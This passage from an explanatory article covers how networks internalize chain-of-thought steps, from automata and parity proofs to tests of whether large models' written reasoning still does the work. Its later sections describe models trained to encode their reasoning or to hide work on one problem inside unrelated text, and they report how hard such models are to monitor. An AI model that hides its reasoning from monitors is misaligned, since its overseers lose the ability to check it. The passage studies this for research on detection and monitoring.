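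Even if a model really does answer at once, having a final state similar to another model's would not show that the two compute the answer in the same way. One model could work out 12 × 34 by adding 48 and 360 and another by columns, and both could end in nearly the same state because both are about to write the same digit. A better comparison would examine the intermediate layers and test whether their states play the same role in the calculation, for example by changing one intermediate result in each model and checking whether both answers change in the same way.

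## Automata and parity: intermediate steps merged into parallel computation

A network with fewer layers than steps cannot give each step its own layer, so if it still gets the answer right, it must have merged some steps. Simple machines called semiautomata are useful for studying this because researchers can lengthen their calculations without making any step harder.

A semiautomaton has a set of states, a set of inputs and a transition function δ, which gives the next state:

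qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ).

In a counter modulo n, the states and inputs are the numbers from 0 to n − 1, and δ adds the input to the state and keeps the remainder after division by n. With n = 7 and a starting state of 0, the inputs 3, 6, 5 and 4 lead through the states 3, 2 and 0 to the final state 4. A model with explicit CoT writes these states one after another. A model could instead add up all the inputs, which gives 18, and take the remainder once, reaching 4 without computing the states in between.

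Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that every semiautomaton has a parallel solution. By "shortcut" they mean a correct algorithm with far fewer layers than steps, not a rule that works only on familiar inputs. A counter modulo 2 needs only one layer, because attention can add up the inputs and the MLP block can find the remainder.

Adding up the inputs doesn't work when their order matters. Suppose each input rearranges three letters. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then moving the first letter to the end gives ACB, while the opposite order gives CBA. A network can still repeatedly merge neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, as it can with chained equations, and cover T inputs in about log₂ T layers.

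### Twenty-five steps in four layers

Tsilivis and colleagues trained four-layer networks on counters and a version of the three-letter task, to find the final state after 15, 20 or 25 inputs. Each counter run had 50,000 updates, divided equally among the stages of deletion, with 128 new sequences per update. Even a counter modulo 3 has about 850 billion possible sequences of 25 inputs, so a network can't succeed by memorising the 6.4 million it was trained on. They ran each setting with 30 random seeds and counted a run as successful if its accuracy on new sequences was above 95%.

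Direct training failed, while training with all the states written out succeeded. Deleting the states from the left often produced networks that gave the right final state immediately, including on the three-letter task. Nearly every run either succeeded fully or ended at about chance level.

In some runs even a single layer was enough. For the counter modulo 3, that layer had 512 attention heads, and training used the inductive order, in which the gaps between the remaining steps all grow together. A one-layer network gathers its inputs in one round of attention and then applies one MLP block, so it cannot compute one running total from another. It must have learned a different algorithm from the one in its written steps.

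Transformers can learn such algorithms without reading intermediate states, even though direct training fails. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers to process 100 inputs in a single pass, and the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on each of 19 semiautomata. The networks never received a state as input, but they had to output the state after every input. Many of these targets are easy because early states depend on few inputs, with the third state depending on only three. When the researchers hid most of the targets in a harder task, rearranging five objects, the transformers no longer reliably found a good solution. Intermediate results therefore seem to help mainly as training targets, as column totals do in multiplication.

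### Width against depth

If internalized steps occupied one layer each, extra layers should make internalization easier. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this on 25 additions modulo 7 by varying the shape of a network while keeping its number of parameters roughly constant. These are their three largest networks, with about 20 million parameters each:

| Layers | Size of hidden states | Width of MLP blocks | Heads per layer |
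|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 4,096 | 128 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,024 | 128 |
| 25 | 344 | 512 | 86 |

Extra width raised the success rate more than extra depth did. The 25-layer networks did poorly even though they had a layer for every addition. The results were similar modulo 11 and 13. Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that the network spreads the steps across its width instead of doing them one after another in successive layers.

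The comparison between 4 and 10 layers supports this best, because those networks differ only in depth and MLP width. The 25-layer network also has smaller hidden states and fewer heads, and in a separate experiment on the counter modulo 2, more heads made success more likely. Very deep and narrow networks can also be hard to train for reasons unrelated to the algorithm they would use. Success rates also don't show how a network performs the task it has learned. Tsilivis and colleagues report no probes or interventions on these networks, so the one-layer result is stronger evidence for merging than the comparison of shapes.

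This finding is compatible with that of Lin and colleagues, whose network instead passed results from one equation to the next. Their network had 12 layers and was trained on problems of at most five steps, so it had enough layers to use one for each step, whereas a four-layer network with 25 inputs does not.

### Why prime moduli are harder

Tsilivis and colleagues also trained networks on every counter from modulo 3 to modulo 17. The networks succeeded noticeably less often when the modulus was prime. Counters modulo 11 and 13 were harder to internalize than counters modulo 14, 15 and 16, even though the larger counters have more states. Widening the MLP blocks from 256 to 2,048 generally raised success rates, but less so for prime moduli.

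Their proposed explanation uses the Chinese remainder theorem. If a modulus is a product of factors that share no common divisor, a number's remainders for the separate factors together determine its remainder for the product. For 15 = 3 × 5, suppose the inputs add up to 44. The remainder is 2 modulo 3 and 4 modulo 5, and the only number from 0 to 14 with both remainders is 14. A network can therefore keep two small counters side by side in place of one large one. (The pentagonal prism in Bai and colleagues' multiplication network relies on the same fact.)

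Tsilivis and colleagues turn this into an explicit transformer. In the first layer, each position adds its own number to the one before it. In the next layer, it adds the result from two positions back, then from four, then from eight, so each position covers twice as many inputs after every layer. The MLP block does each addition separately for every prime-power factor of the modulus. If these factors are N₁, …, N_m, the block needs a width of at most

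4(N₁ + … + N_m) + 2m + 4.

| Modulus | Prime-power factors | MLP width by this formula |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 50 |
| 12 | 3 and 4 | 36 |
| 13 | 13 | 58 |
| 14 | 2 and 7 | 44 |
| 15 | 3 and 5 | 40 |
| 16 | 16 | 70 |
| 17 | 17 | 74 |

They conjecture that counters with small factors are easier to internalize because the finished solution is smaller, so the network needs fewer examples to learn it.

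This fits 14 and 15 but not 16, which is a power of a single prime. By the formula, 16 needs a wider block than 11 or 13, yet it was easier than both. The trained networks can't have used exactly this construction, because it takes five layers for 25 inputs and a starting state, and they had four. Even the narrowest network, with a width of 256, had room for such blocks.

A composite modulus might instead help by allowing partial progress. Learning whether the total is even or odd halves the possible answers modulo 16, and a network could then learn the remainders modulo 4 and 8. A prime modulus has no such intermediate remainders. This would explain why 16 is easy, but Tsilivis and colleagues do not test this explanation. Liang and Pan's account of why primes were hard in their own experiments does not apply here, because adding a given number modulo n never maps two different remainders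 to the same one.

### How accuracy on unusual inputs declines

The networks with written states remained accurate on inputs from a different distribution, but the internalized ones often did not. Tsilivis and colleagues tracked accuracy on these inputs throughout training in two runs with 25 inputs, one modulo 3 and one modulo 4, and found that it fell as they removed more states.

Every input value was equally likely during training, but the out-of-distribution test favoured large values. For 25 inputs modulo 3, this raised the average sum from 25 to 40, and only about one training sequence in 8,000 had a sum of 40 or more.

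The difference should hardly affect a network that writes its states. Modulo 3, each step combines one of three states with one of three inputs, and all nine combinations are common in training. But a network that adds up all the inputs has to find the remainder of a sum between 0 and 50. If its MLP block learns the remainder separately for each sum, it will be unreliable for sums that were rare in training. Tsilivis and colleagues offer essentially this explanation, saying that as fewer states are written, the MLP block has to take the remainder of a sum of more numbers, and evenly distributed inputs may not be enough for it to learn this robustly.

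Liu and colleagues had found more direct evidence in their single-pass transformers. On the counter modulo 2, they grouped test sequences by the number of ones, and accuracy was lower for counts that were rare in training. Some attention heads also spread their weight evenly over the inputs, as a head that computes a sum would. Tsilivis and colleagues did not group their errors this way, so their explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis for internalized networks.

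More layers helped on unusual inputs modulo 2, but deeper networks were still weak on such inputs modulo 3 and 5. The finished models therefore do not meet the strict definition of internalization, which covers every input.

### Training on all lengths at once

Tsilivis and colleagues found that the stages of deletion don't have to come in order. They drew each batch from a randomly chosen stage and added a token after the question indicating how long the answer should be. With the same total number of examples, networks trained on this mixture also learned to give the final state directly.

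Success seems to depend on including problems of intermediate difficulty in the training data. Direct training on multiplication similarly benefited from mixed lengths and easier problems. The paper connects the result to the wider idea of positive distribution shift, in which training on a different distribution makes a hard one learnable. In an earlier experiment on parity, *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) also mixed long and short solutions, but the data contained only complete solutions and bare answers, with nothing in between, and reinforcement learning followed.

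The mixture also has a practical advantage, because the length token lets the user choose whether the network answers immediately or writes out all the states. When the network writes them out, it regains better accuracy on unusual inputs, whereas a network trained by gradual deletion does not. The mixture does not make direct answers robust.

Mixing also worked in a plain feedforward network without attention. The network had to find the parity of 12 secret bits among 25, with 10% of the training labels flipped. It received 11 extra inputs as hints, giving the parity of the first secret bit, of the first two, and so on. Direct training without useful hints failed. Mixing all the stages from the beginning succeeded, and so did removing the hints one by one, starting with those closest to the answer. That order failed in transformers, but this network has no position labels to relearn and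 doesn't lose positions to compute in as hints are removed. Its success therefore fits both explanations of the transformers' failure.

### Why four secret bits are hard to find

Parity is the task for which researchers have proved that internalization works. Suppose the input has eight bits, and the secret bits that count are the second, third, fifth and eighth. For the input 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 1, these are 0, 1, 0 and 1. An even number of them are 1, so the answer is 0, and the written steps before it are the running parities 0, 1 and 1.

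If a network has found three of the four secret bits, the fourth can still flip the answer, so its prediction is right half of the time. The same is true of every other wrong set of bits. Gradient descent relies on small changes that reduce the error, but finding only some of the secret bits doesn't reduce it.

There are only 70 ways to choose four secret bits from eight, few enough to try one by one, but about 145 million ways to choose 16 from 30. For methods that learn only from slightly noisy averages over the data, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives a lower bound of order nᵏ queries to find k secret bits among n. Yet about k log n examples contain enough information to identify the set, so the obstacle is the amount of computation rather than a lack of data.

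Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove a related limit for gradient methods. If the number of secret bits grows in proportion to the length of the input, no method that uses a polynomial number of gradients can do meaningfully better than chance. The proof assumes that each gradient may contain a tiny worst-case error. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the gradient is almost the same whichever bits are secret, and the error can hide the remaining difference. The limit does not apply to every algorithm. If the labels contain no errors, a program that works with individual examples can treat each as a linear equation and solve the system quickly by Gaussian elimination.

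*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that one transformer layer can represent the solution, so capacity is not the problem either. Under a limit on memory, direct training still needs a number of examples exponential in k, while training with written steps needs a number almost linear in the input length. Once the network can read the parity of the first two secret bits, the next written token depends on only one more input bit. That bit then correlates with the target, so training can find it.

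### One layer that adds one bit at a time

Written steps make parity learnable, but they also have to be written out each time the model answers. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that gradual deletion can remove them without losing the solution. Their simplified network has one layer, and its output at position i is

f(a)ᵢ = σ(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ aⱼ), summed over all positions j ≤ i.

Here aⱼ is the bit at position j, and Wᵢⱼ is the trainable weight with which position i attends to it. The fixed function σ is 0 at every even integer, 1 at every odd integer, and linear in between.

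The last input position predicts whatever token comes right after the question. When the first remaining step disappears, this position gets a new target that includes one more secret bit. With the four secret bits x₂, x₃, x₅ and x₈, training goes through four phases:

| Phase | Target at the last input position | Sum learned by the end of the phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parity of x₂ | −x₂ |
| 2 | parity of x₂, x₃ | −x₂ − x₃ |
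| 3 | parity of x₂, x₃, x₅ | −x₂ − x₃ − x₅ |
| 4 | parity of x₂, x₃, x₅, x₈ | −x₂ − x₃ − x₅ − x₈ |

The minus signs don't affect parity, since −2 and 2 are both even. For the input 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 1, the final sum is −2, so the answer is 0. The network now computes the parity of all four bits at once, and the partial parities from the written steps no longer appear anywhere.

The start of phase 3 shows why each phase is easy. The network already has the sum −x₂ − x₃, and the new target differs from the old one exactly when x₅ is 1. The network therefore only has to learn to subtract x₅. Let v be the amount by which the changing weights have lowered the sum for a given input. As long as v is within 1 of x₅, the zigzag shape of σ makes the squared error for that input exactly

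½(v − x₅)².

This is the error of an ordinary linear regression that predicts x₅ from the input bits, which include x₅ itself. A problem that gradient descent solves easily has replaced a search among exponentially many sets. Much of the proof shows that v stays close enough to x₅ throughout the phase for the formula to hold.

The theorem covers uniformly random inputs with d bits, k of them secret. The learning rate must be proportional to 1/d and the number of updates per phase, M, proportional to d. Each phase uses a new batch of at least

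B ≥ C d³ log(kM/δ)

examples, where C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the finished network then gives the right answer for all 2ᵈ possible inputs, after a total running time that is polynomial in d.

The proof relies on several simplifications. The attention is linear, so its weights don't have to be positive or sum to one, and they depend only on positions. After each phase, the algorithm rounds all weights to the nearest whole number. In an experiment with nine secret bits among 20, the network also found the right bits without this step, so rounding may matter more for the proof than for training.

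From the second phase on, the loss counts only the first token after the question. The masking rule prevents the last input position from reading any written steps, so the remaining steps do not affect what the model learns there. In this proof, deleting steps helps only by changing the target in small increments. The remaining steps might also help in multiplication, but the proof does not address that.

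The most important simplification is replacing the MLP block with a fixed function σ that gives the correct parity of any whole number from the start. In the experiments on counters, the MLP block had to learn to compute parity from examples. Tsilivis and colleagues believe this difference is the main reason their theorem guarantees correct answers on every input while their trained networks fail on unusual ones.

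### One layer for each level of a tree

Huang and colleagues prove a similar result with a different internal solution. They represent bits as 1 and −1, so that parity becomes multiplication, and arrange the written steps as a tree. With the same four secret bits, the steps are

b₉ = b₂ · b₃, b₁₀ = b₅ · b₈, b₁₁ = b₉ · b₁₀,

and b₁₁ is the answer. If −1 stands for a one, the example gives b₉ = −1, b₁₀ = −1 and b₁₁ = 1, which again means even.

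Their schedule removes one level of the tree at a time. In the first stage, all the steps are present, and the first layer learns to compute the lowest level, b₉ and b₁₀. The schedule then blanks out these two steps, and the second layer learns to compute b₁₁ from the first layer's results. Each level has half as many steps as the one below, so k secret bits need log₂ k stages and the same number of layers. For 16 secret bits, that makes 4 stages, compared with 15 if the steps were removed one by one.

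Within a layer, a position learns to attend equally to the two values it has to combine. Their average is 1 or −1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. A fixed function φ with φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1 and φ(0) = −1 turns this average into the product of the two values.

To keep the layers from interfering with one another during training, the proof relies on several special features:

- Zeros replace the deleted steps, so the text keeps its length. For k secret bits, the network has k − 1 extra positions in which to compute. Ordinary stepwise internalization shortens the text instead.
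- A special attention mask lets each of these positions read only from lower levels of the tree, and not from its neighbours on the same level.
- Fixed gates allow each layer to write new results only at the positions of its own level. Without them, an untrained layer would average over many random bits, get a value near 0 and write almost the same −1 everywhere, which would drown out the signal for later layers.
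- Rounding the weights after each update keeps finished layers unchanged while the next one trains.

Training changes only the attention weights, and everything else in the network is fixed in advance. The theorem assumes that the number of secret bits is a power of two and grows in proportion to the input length n. With slightly more than n² examples per stage and a suitable learning rate, one update per stage is enough to bring the trained network's output very close to the correct answer, with high probability, for large n.

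In an experiment with 16 secret bits among 30, a four-layer network of this design reached 100% accuracy after 2,000 updates. The loss jumped each time the schedule removed a level, then quickly fell back to nearly zero. In the finished network, each position attended to exactly the two values it had to combine. Huang and colleagues note that using the schedule with real language models would require some way to divide ordinary reasoning into levels, which parity already has.

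### Two solutions to the same task

| | Tsilivis and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | log₂ k |
| Training stages | k | log₂ k |
| Extra positions when answering | none | k − 1 |
| Values combined at one position | all k secret bits | 2 |
| Partial parities inside the finished network | none | one level of the tree per layer |

A probe would find the written steps in the tree network, in order from the lowest layer to the highest, but none of them in the one-layer network. Both networks learned parity by gradual deletion and answer correctly, so neither the task nor the general training method determines whether written steps remain as intermediate results.

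If their fixed functions had to be learned, the tree network should also handle unusual inputs better than the one-layer network. The one-layer network would have to learn the right parity for every sum up to k, including sums that are rare in training, while the tree network would only have to learn the product of two values, whose four combinations are all common in training. Neither paper tests this prediction.

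In each proof, the design of the network largely determines which solution training finds. A single layer can't build a tree, and the tree network can't combine all the bits at once because φ works only for two values. In the experiment, φ(t) = −cos(πt), so three bits of 1 and one of −1, which average 0.5, produce 0 instead of 1 or −1. The theorems show that gradual deletion can lead gradient descent to solutions that direct training provably struggles to find. They don't predict what happens in an ordinary transformer, which has several layers, learns its own MLP blocks and could use either solution or a mixture of both.

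The form of the written steps may also matter, since one proof uses a running parity and the other a tree. Training the same unrestricted network on both forms, then probing it for partial parities, would separate the effect of the form from that of the architecture. So far, the counters that a single layer internalized are the clearest case of a network with trainable MLP blocks dropping the written steps entirely.

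## Testing whether a large model's written steps still do the work

Today's large general-purpose models can still reason at length in text before they answer, but their answers may no longer depend on that text. Suppose a model has written 48 + 360 for 12 × 34, and a tester changes the 48 to 58 before the model answers. A model that adds the written numbers will answer 418, while a model that has already worked out the product internally may still answer 408.

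In experiments from 2023, editing a model's written steps changed its final answer only some of the time. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) builds on those experiments and defines three scores based on this kind of interference.

### Removing, rewording and replacing the text

The model first writes its reasoning and an answer A. Let p_orig be the probability it gives to A after this reasoning. The tester then alters the reasoning and measures the probability of A again.

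| Measure | Interference | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The prompt tells the model to write no reasoning | (log p_orig − log p_nec) / −(log p_orig + log p_nec) |
| Paraphrasability | A second model rewords the reasoning | (log p_para − log p_orig) / −(log p_para + log p_orig) |
| Substantivity | Reasoning about an unrelated task, equally long, takes its place | (log p_orig − log p_sub) / −(log p_orig + log p_sub) |

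All three scores lie between −1 and 1. If removing the text lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.1, necessity is 0.91. Paraphrasability has the opposite sign, so it is negative when rewording the text lowers that probability.

Different uses of the text should produce different combinations of scores:

| What the model does | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
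| Relies on the meaning of its steps | positive | about 0 | positive |
| Relies on a code in the wording | positive | negative | positive |
| Computes internally while writing uninformative text | positive | about 0 | about 0 |
| Has its answer before it writes | about 0 | unpredictable | unpredictable |

Internalized reasoning differs from the healthy case in the first row only in substantivity. Its necessity stays positive because Liu and colleagues use "internalized" for a model that still needs to write something. The forward pass at each written token gives the model room to compute, even if the tokens express none of the computation. A model trained by stepwise internalization needs no written steps, so its necessity should be near zero. These measures would probably class it with models that make up reasons for an answer they already have.

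The formulas also compare logarithms, which magnifies small changes near certainty. A drop in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 gives a substantivity of 0.82, the same as a drop from 0.9 to 0.35, so a high score doesn't mean the model would get the question wrong without its steps.

### A model trained to write about something else

To test the measures, Liu and colleagues created models with each fault. They chose three puzzles: finding the fewest swaps that make a binary string alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected area in a grid. A separate model, Qwen3-4B, solved 15% to 18% of these without written steps and at least 92.5% with them.

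They then fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on 5,000 examples per puzzle. For the internalized version, they kept the correct answers but replaced the reasoning with steps from another task. For example, a question about a binary string came with steps about calendar dates. A second version learned to write its steps in a code that replaced digits with syllables or words. A third received the answer in the prompt before writing its reasoning.

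Training lasted one epoch. Liu and colleagues compared the scores at four checkpoints with those at the start, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread. Substantivity detected the internalized version on all three puzzles, and the difference grew during training. Necessity detected the version that already had the answer. Paraphrasability detected the code most clearly at the earlier checkpoints, but the signal later faded, so a developer who tested only the finished model might miss it.

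The substantivity test was easier than a realistic case would be. The internalized model was already writing about an unrelated task, so replacing its text with other unrelated text should make little difference, whatever happens inside the model. Even a model that guessed could score near zero, because p_orig is the probability of the answer it gave, right or wrong. Accuracy is therefore needed to show that the model computed anything, and Liu and colleagues found it hard to keep accuracy high while training models to write codes or irrelevant text. Anyone who saw text about calendar dates under a question about a binary string would also notice the problem without a measure. Liu and colleagues did not test the harder case, in which a model internalizes its reasoning but writes text that looks relevant.

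Liu and colleagues also warn that removing or replacing the text puts a model in an unfamiliar situation. A model trained heavily on one format may do badly just because the format has changed, which would make its text seem more important than it is.

The measures have been suggested for use on models in everyday use, but single responses may be too noisy. For the coded model, average paraphrasability was between −0.020 and −0.048, depending on how the text was reworded, with standard deviations of 0.043 to 0.059. The difference from zero is about as large as the ordinary variation, so detecting it takes many questions.

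Other behavioral scores have similar problems. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) measure whether a model's behavior under a neutral prompt is closer to its behavior with written reasoning or without it. Before they corrected for output length, even single-step sums scored high. They caution that a positive score does not prove hidden reasoning.

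### Counting to a hundred before answering

Researchers can also give a model extra positions that contain no information about the problem. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) inserted filler tokens between the question and the answer. They tried 17 kinds of filler, including numbers in order, animal names, Fibonacci numbers and the word "pause" repeated, and kept each sequence the same for every question.

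Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 large models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, using 1,000 problems for each task. A third task, counting the variables in a piece of code, was too easy for most of the models. The prompt contained ten solved examples and told the model to answer immediately. Where the provider allowed it, they also began the model's reply with "Answer:" so that it could not start reasoning in text.

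The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models, without fillers and after the numbers from 1 to 100.

| Model | Arithmetic: no filler | Arithmetic: filler | Multiplication: no filler | Multiplication: filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
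| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Baherwani and colleagues report gains of at most 13 percentage points across their experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but about 90% of its outputs contained written reasoning despite the instructions. The researchers discarded those outputs, and the remaining ones were probably for easier problems, because the model reasons in writing more often on hard ones. Opus 4.5's score fell from 67.4%, when 61% of its outputs contained written reasoning, to between 57% and 58% once the researchers prevented it. They could not prevent it in GPT-5.5, so that model's near-perfect scores may also be inflated.

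Comparisons between models are also less reliable than comparisons within a single model. Qwen3.5-397B solved 99.3% of the multiplication problems through a commercial service but 90.6% when the researchers ran it themselves.

### What the extra positions contribute

Gains from fillers suggest that the model computes at those positions, and the effect of filler placement in Opus 4.5 supports this. Repeating "pause" after the question raised multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points, compared with only 1.6 points when it was repeated before the question. Positions before the question can't access the numbers under the masking rule, so they can't help multiply them.

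An experiment on Qwen3-235B complicates this explanation. Without solved examples in the prompt, counting raised its multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question. The model therefore cannot have used those positions to work on the problem in this case. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the fillers may instead change how the model distributes its attention, or shift the position of the answer.

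Fillers can also affect a model's behavior in cruder ways. Using animal names as filler reduced the locally run Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to zero, because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers.

The variable-counting task offers more evidence of computation at the filler positions. Qwen3-235B benefited more from animal names as filler than from Fibonacci numbers. At layer 75 of 94, a linear probe on the average hidden state of the animal names predicted the correct answer 70.0% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the Fibonacci numbers and 20% by chance. The hidden states therefore contained information about the answer, though the probe doesn't show whether the model used it.

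Baherwani and colleagues also used activation patching, replacing hidden states at the Fibonacci positions with states from the animal names. Patching the whole sequence at any of the tested layers up to layer 30 recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy. They conclude that the benefit arises in early layers. But a hidden state at the very bottom of the model contains little more than the token itself, so swapping every state there is almost the same as swapping the words, and high recovery is expected. The later layers are more informative. Recovery fell to 54% at layer 50 and below zero at layer 70, presumably because the useful information from the fillers had already reached the answer position.

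### Failed attempts to train the effect

Qwen3-235B had benefited from fillers only in some settings, so Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect with reinforcement learning. The model generated its own fillers and was rewarded only for correct answers. On multiplication, it settled on the NATO alphabet, colors and fruits after about 30 updates. The training improved its multiplication but did not make it benefit from fillers. On 10,000 problems, it solved 73.2% without fillers and 73.6% after random-number fillers, a difference well within chance.

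Fine-tuning the model on filler sequences and answers from Opus 4.5 didn't work either. The model learned to reproduce the sequences, but its accuracy improved just as much when it wrote no fillers. Baherwani and colleagues explain that the useful computation takes place in Opus's hidden states, which the copied text doesn't contain. Fillers therefore give a model room for extra computation but no supervision on what to compute, the reverse of stepwise internalization.

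Models can still learn to use fillers. Baherwani and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did so for tasks that allow parallel computation, but only with special training. In Satariyan and colleagues' multiplication experiment, a small network also learned to use the extra positions provided by spaces between digits.

Baherwani and colleagues also tried to make the model hide its work on a second word problem inside its written reasoning about the first. They rewarded correct answers to the second problem and penalized any text under the first that seemed relevant to the second. The model reached 96.5% accuracy on the second problem. Removing the text under the first lowered this to 94.4%, but replacing that text with a single random token restored the full accuracy. The drop therefore came from having nothing there rather than from losing the text's content.

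### What frontier models solve without writing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that let people monitor these models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in their technical report on the same tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties have weakened faster than they expected.

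One test measured how difficult a math problem can be before a model fails to solve it without written steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a broader set of tasks. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, that Astra completes half of the time without written steps. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

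The ability to reason without written steps seems to come largely from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Researchers measure how well it does this by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models with lower perplexity reason better without written steps, and that some changes in architecture also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence of the same relationship with perplexity.

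The experiments on small networks suggest one possible reason for the trend in large models, though nobody has tested it. Ordinary text often gives a result without the steps, so learning to predict it is a form of direct training. It also contains problems of every difficulty, and mixing easy and hard problems made direct training succeed on long multiplication.

### Ability, use and depth

A model that can solve a problem without written steps may still rely on them when it writes them. The time estimates measure what models can do without written steps, while the three measures of Liu and colleagues test how much the steps contribute when a model writes them. Liu and colleagues cite evaluators who noted that written reasoning may be a reliable guide only on tasks a model can't do without it. If so, there are far fewer such tasks for a model that can do 40-minute problems without written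 steps than for one that can only do 6-minute problems.

None of these tests shows how the model reaches its answers. If a model solves a problem that takes people 40 minutes, it could be computing steps in order across its layers, running a parallel algorithm, or using a shortcut that happens to work on competition problems. Human working time is also a poor guide to how many steps are needed, since a model may recall a fact that a student has to derive.

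Results with fillers also don't show what a model can do in a single pass with no extra positions. Fillers let a model do more work in parallel but add hardly any depth. By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, 200 fillers would increase the depth of the 12-layer network described earlier only from 804 operations to 816, whereas 200 written steps would let it chain 200 passes.

For the newest models, even the depth of one pass is uncertain. As draganover notes, Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra made clear gains on tasks that require serial reasoning, such as chains of lookups. Loops would help with such tasks, so part of Astra's 40-minute time horizon may come from sequential steps that an ordinary transformer of the same size would have to write down.
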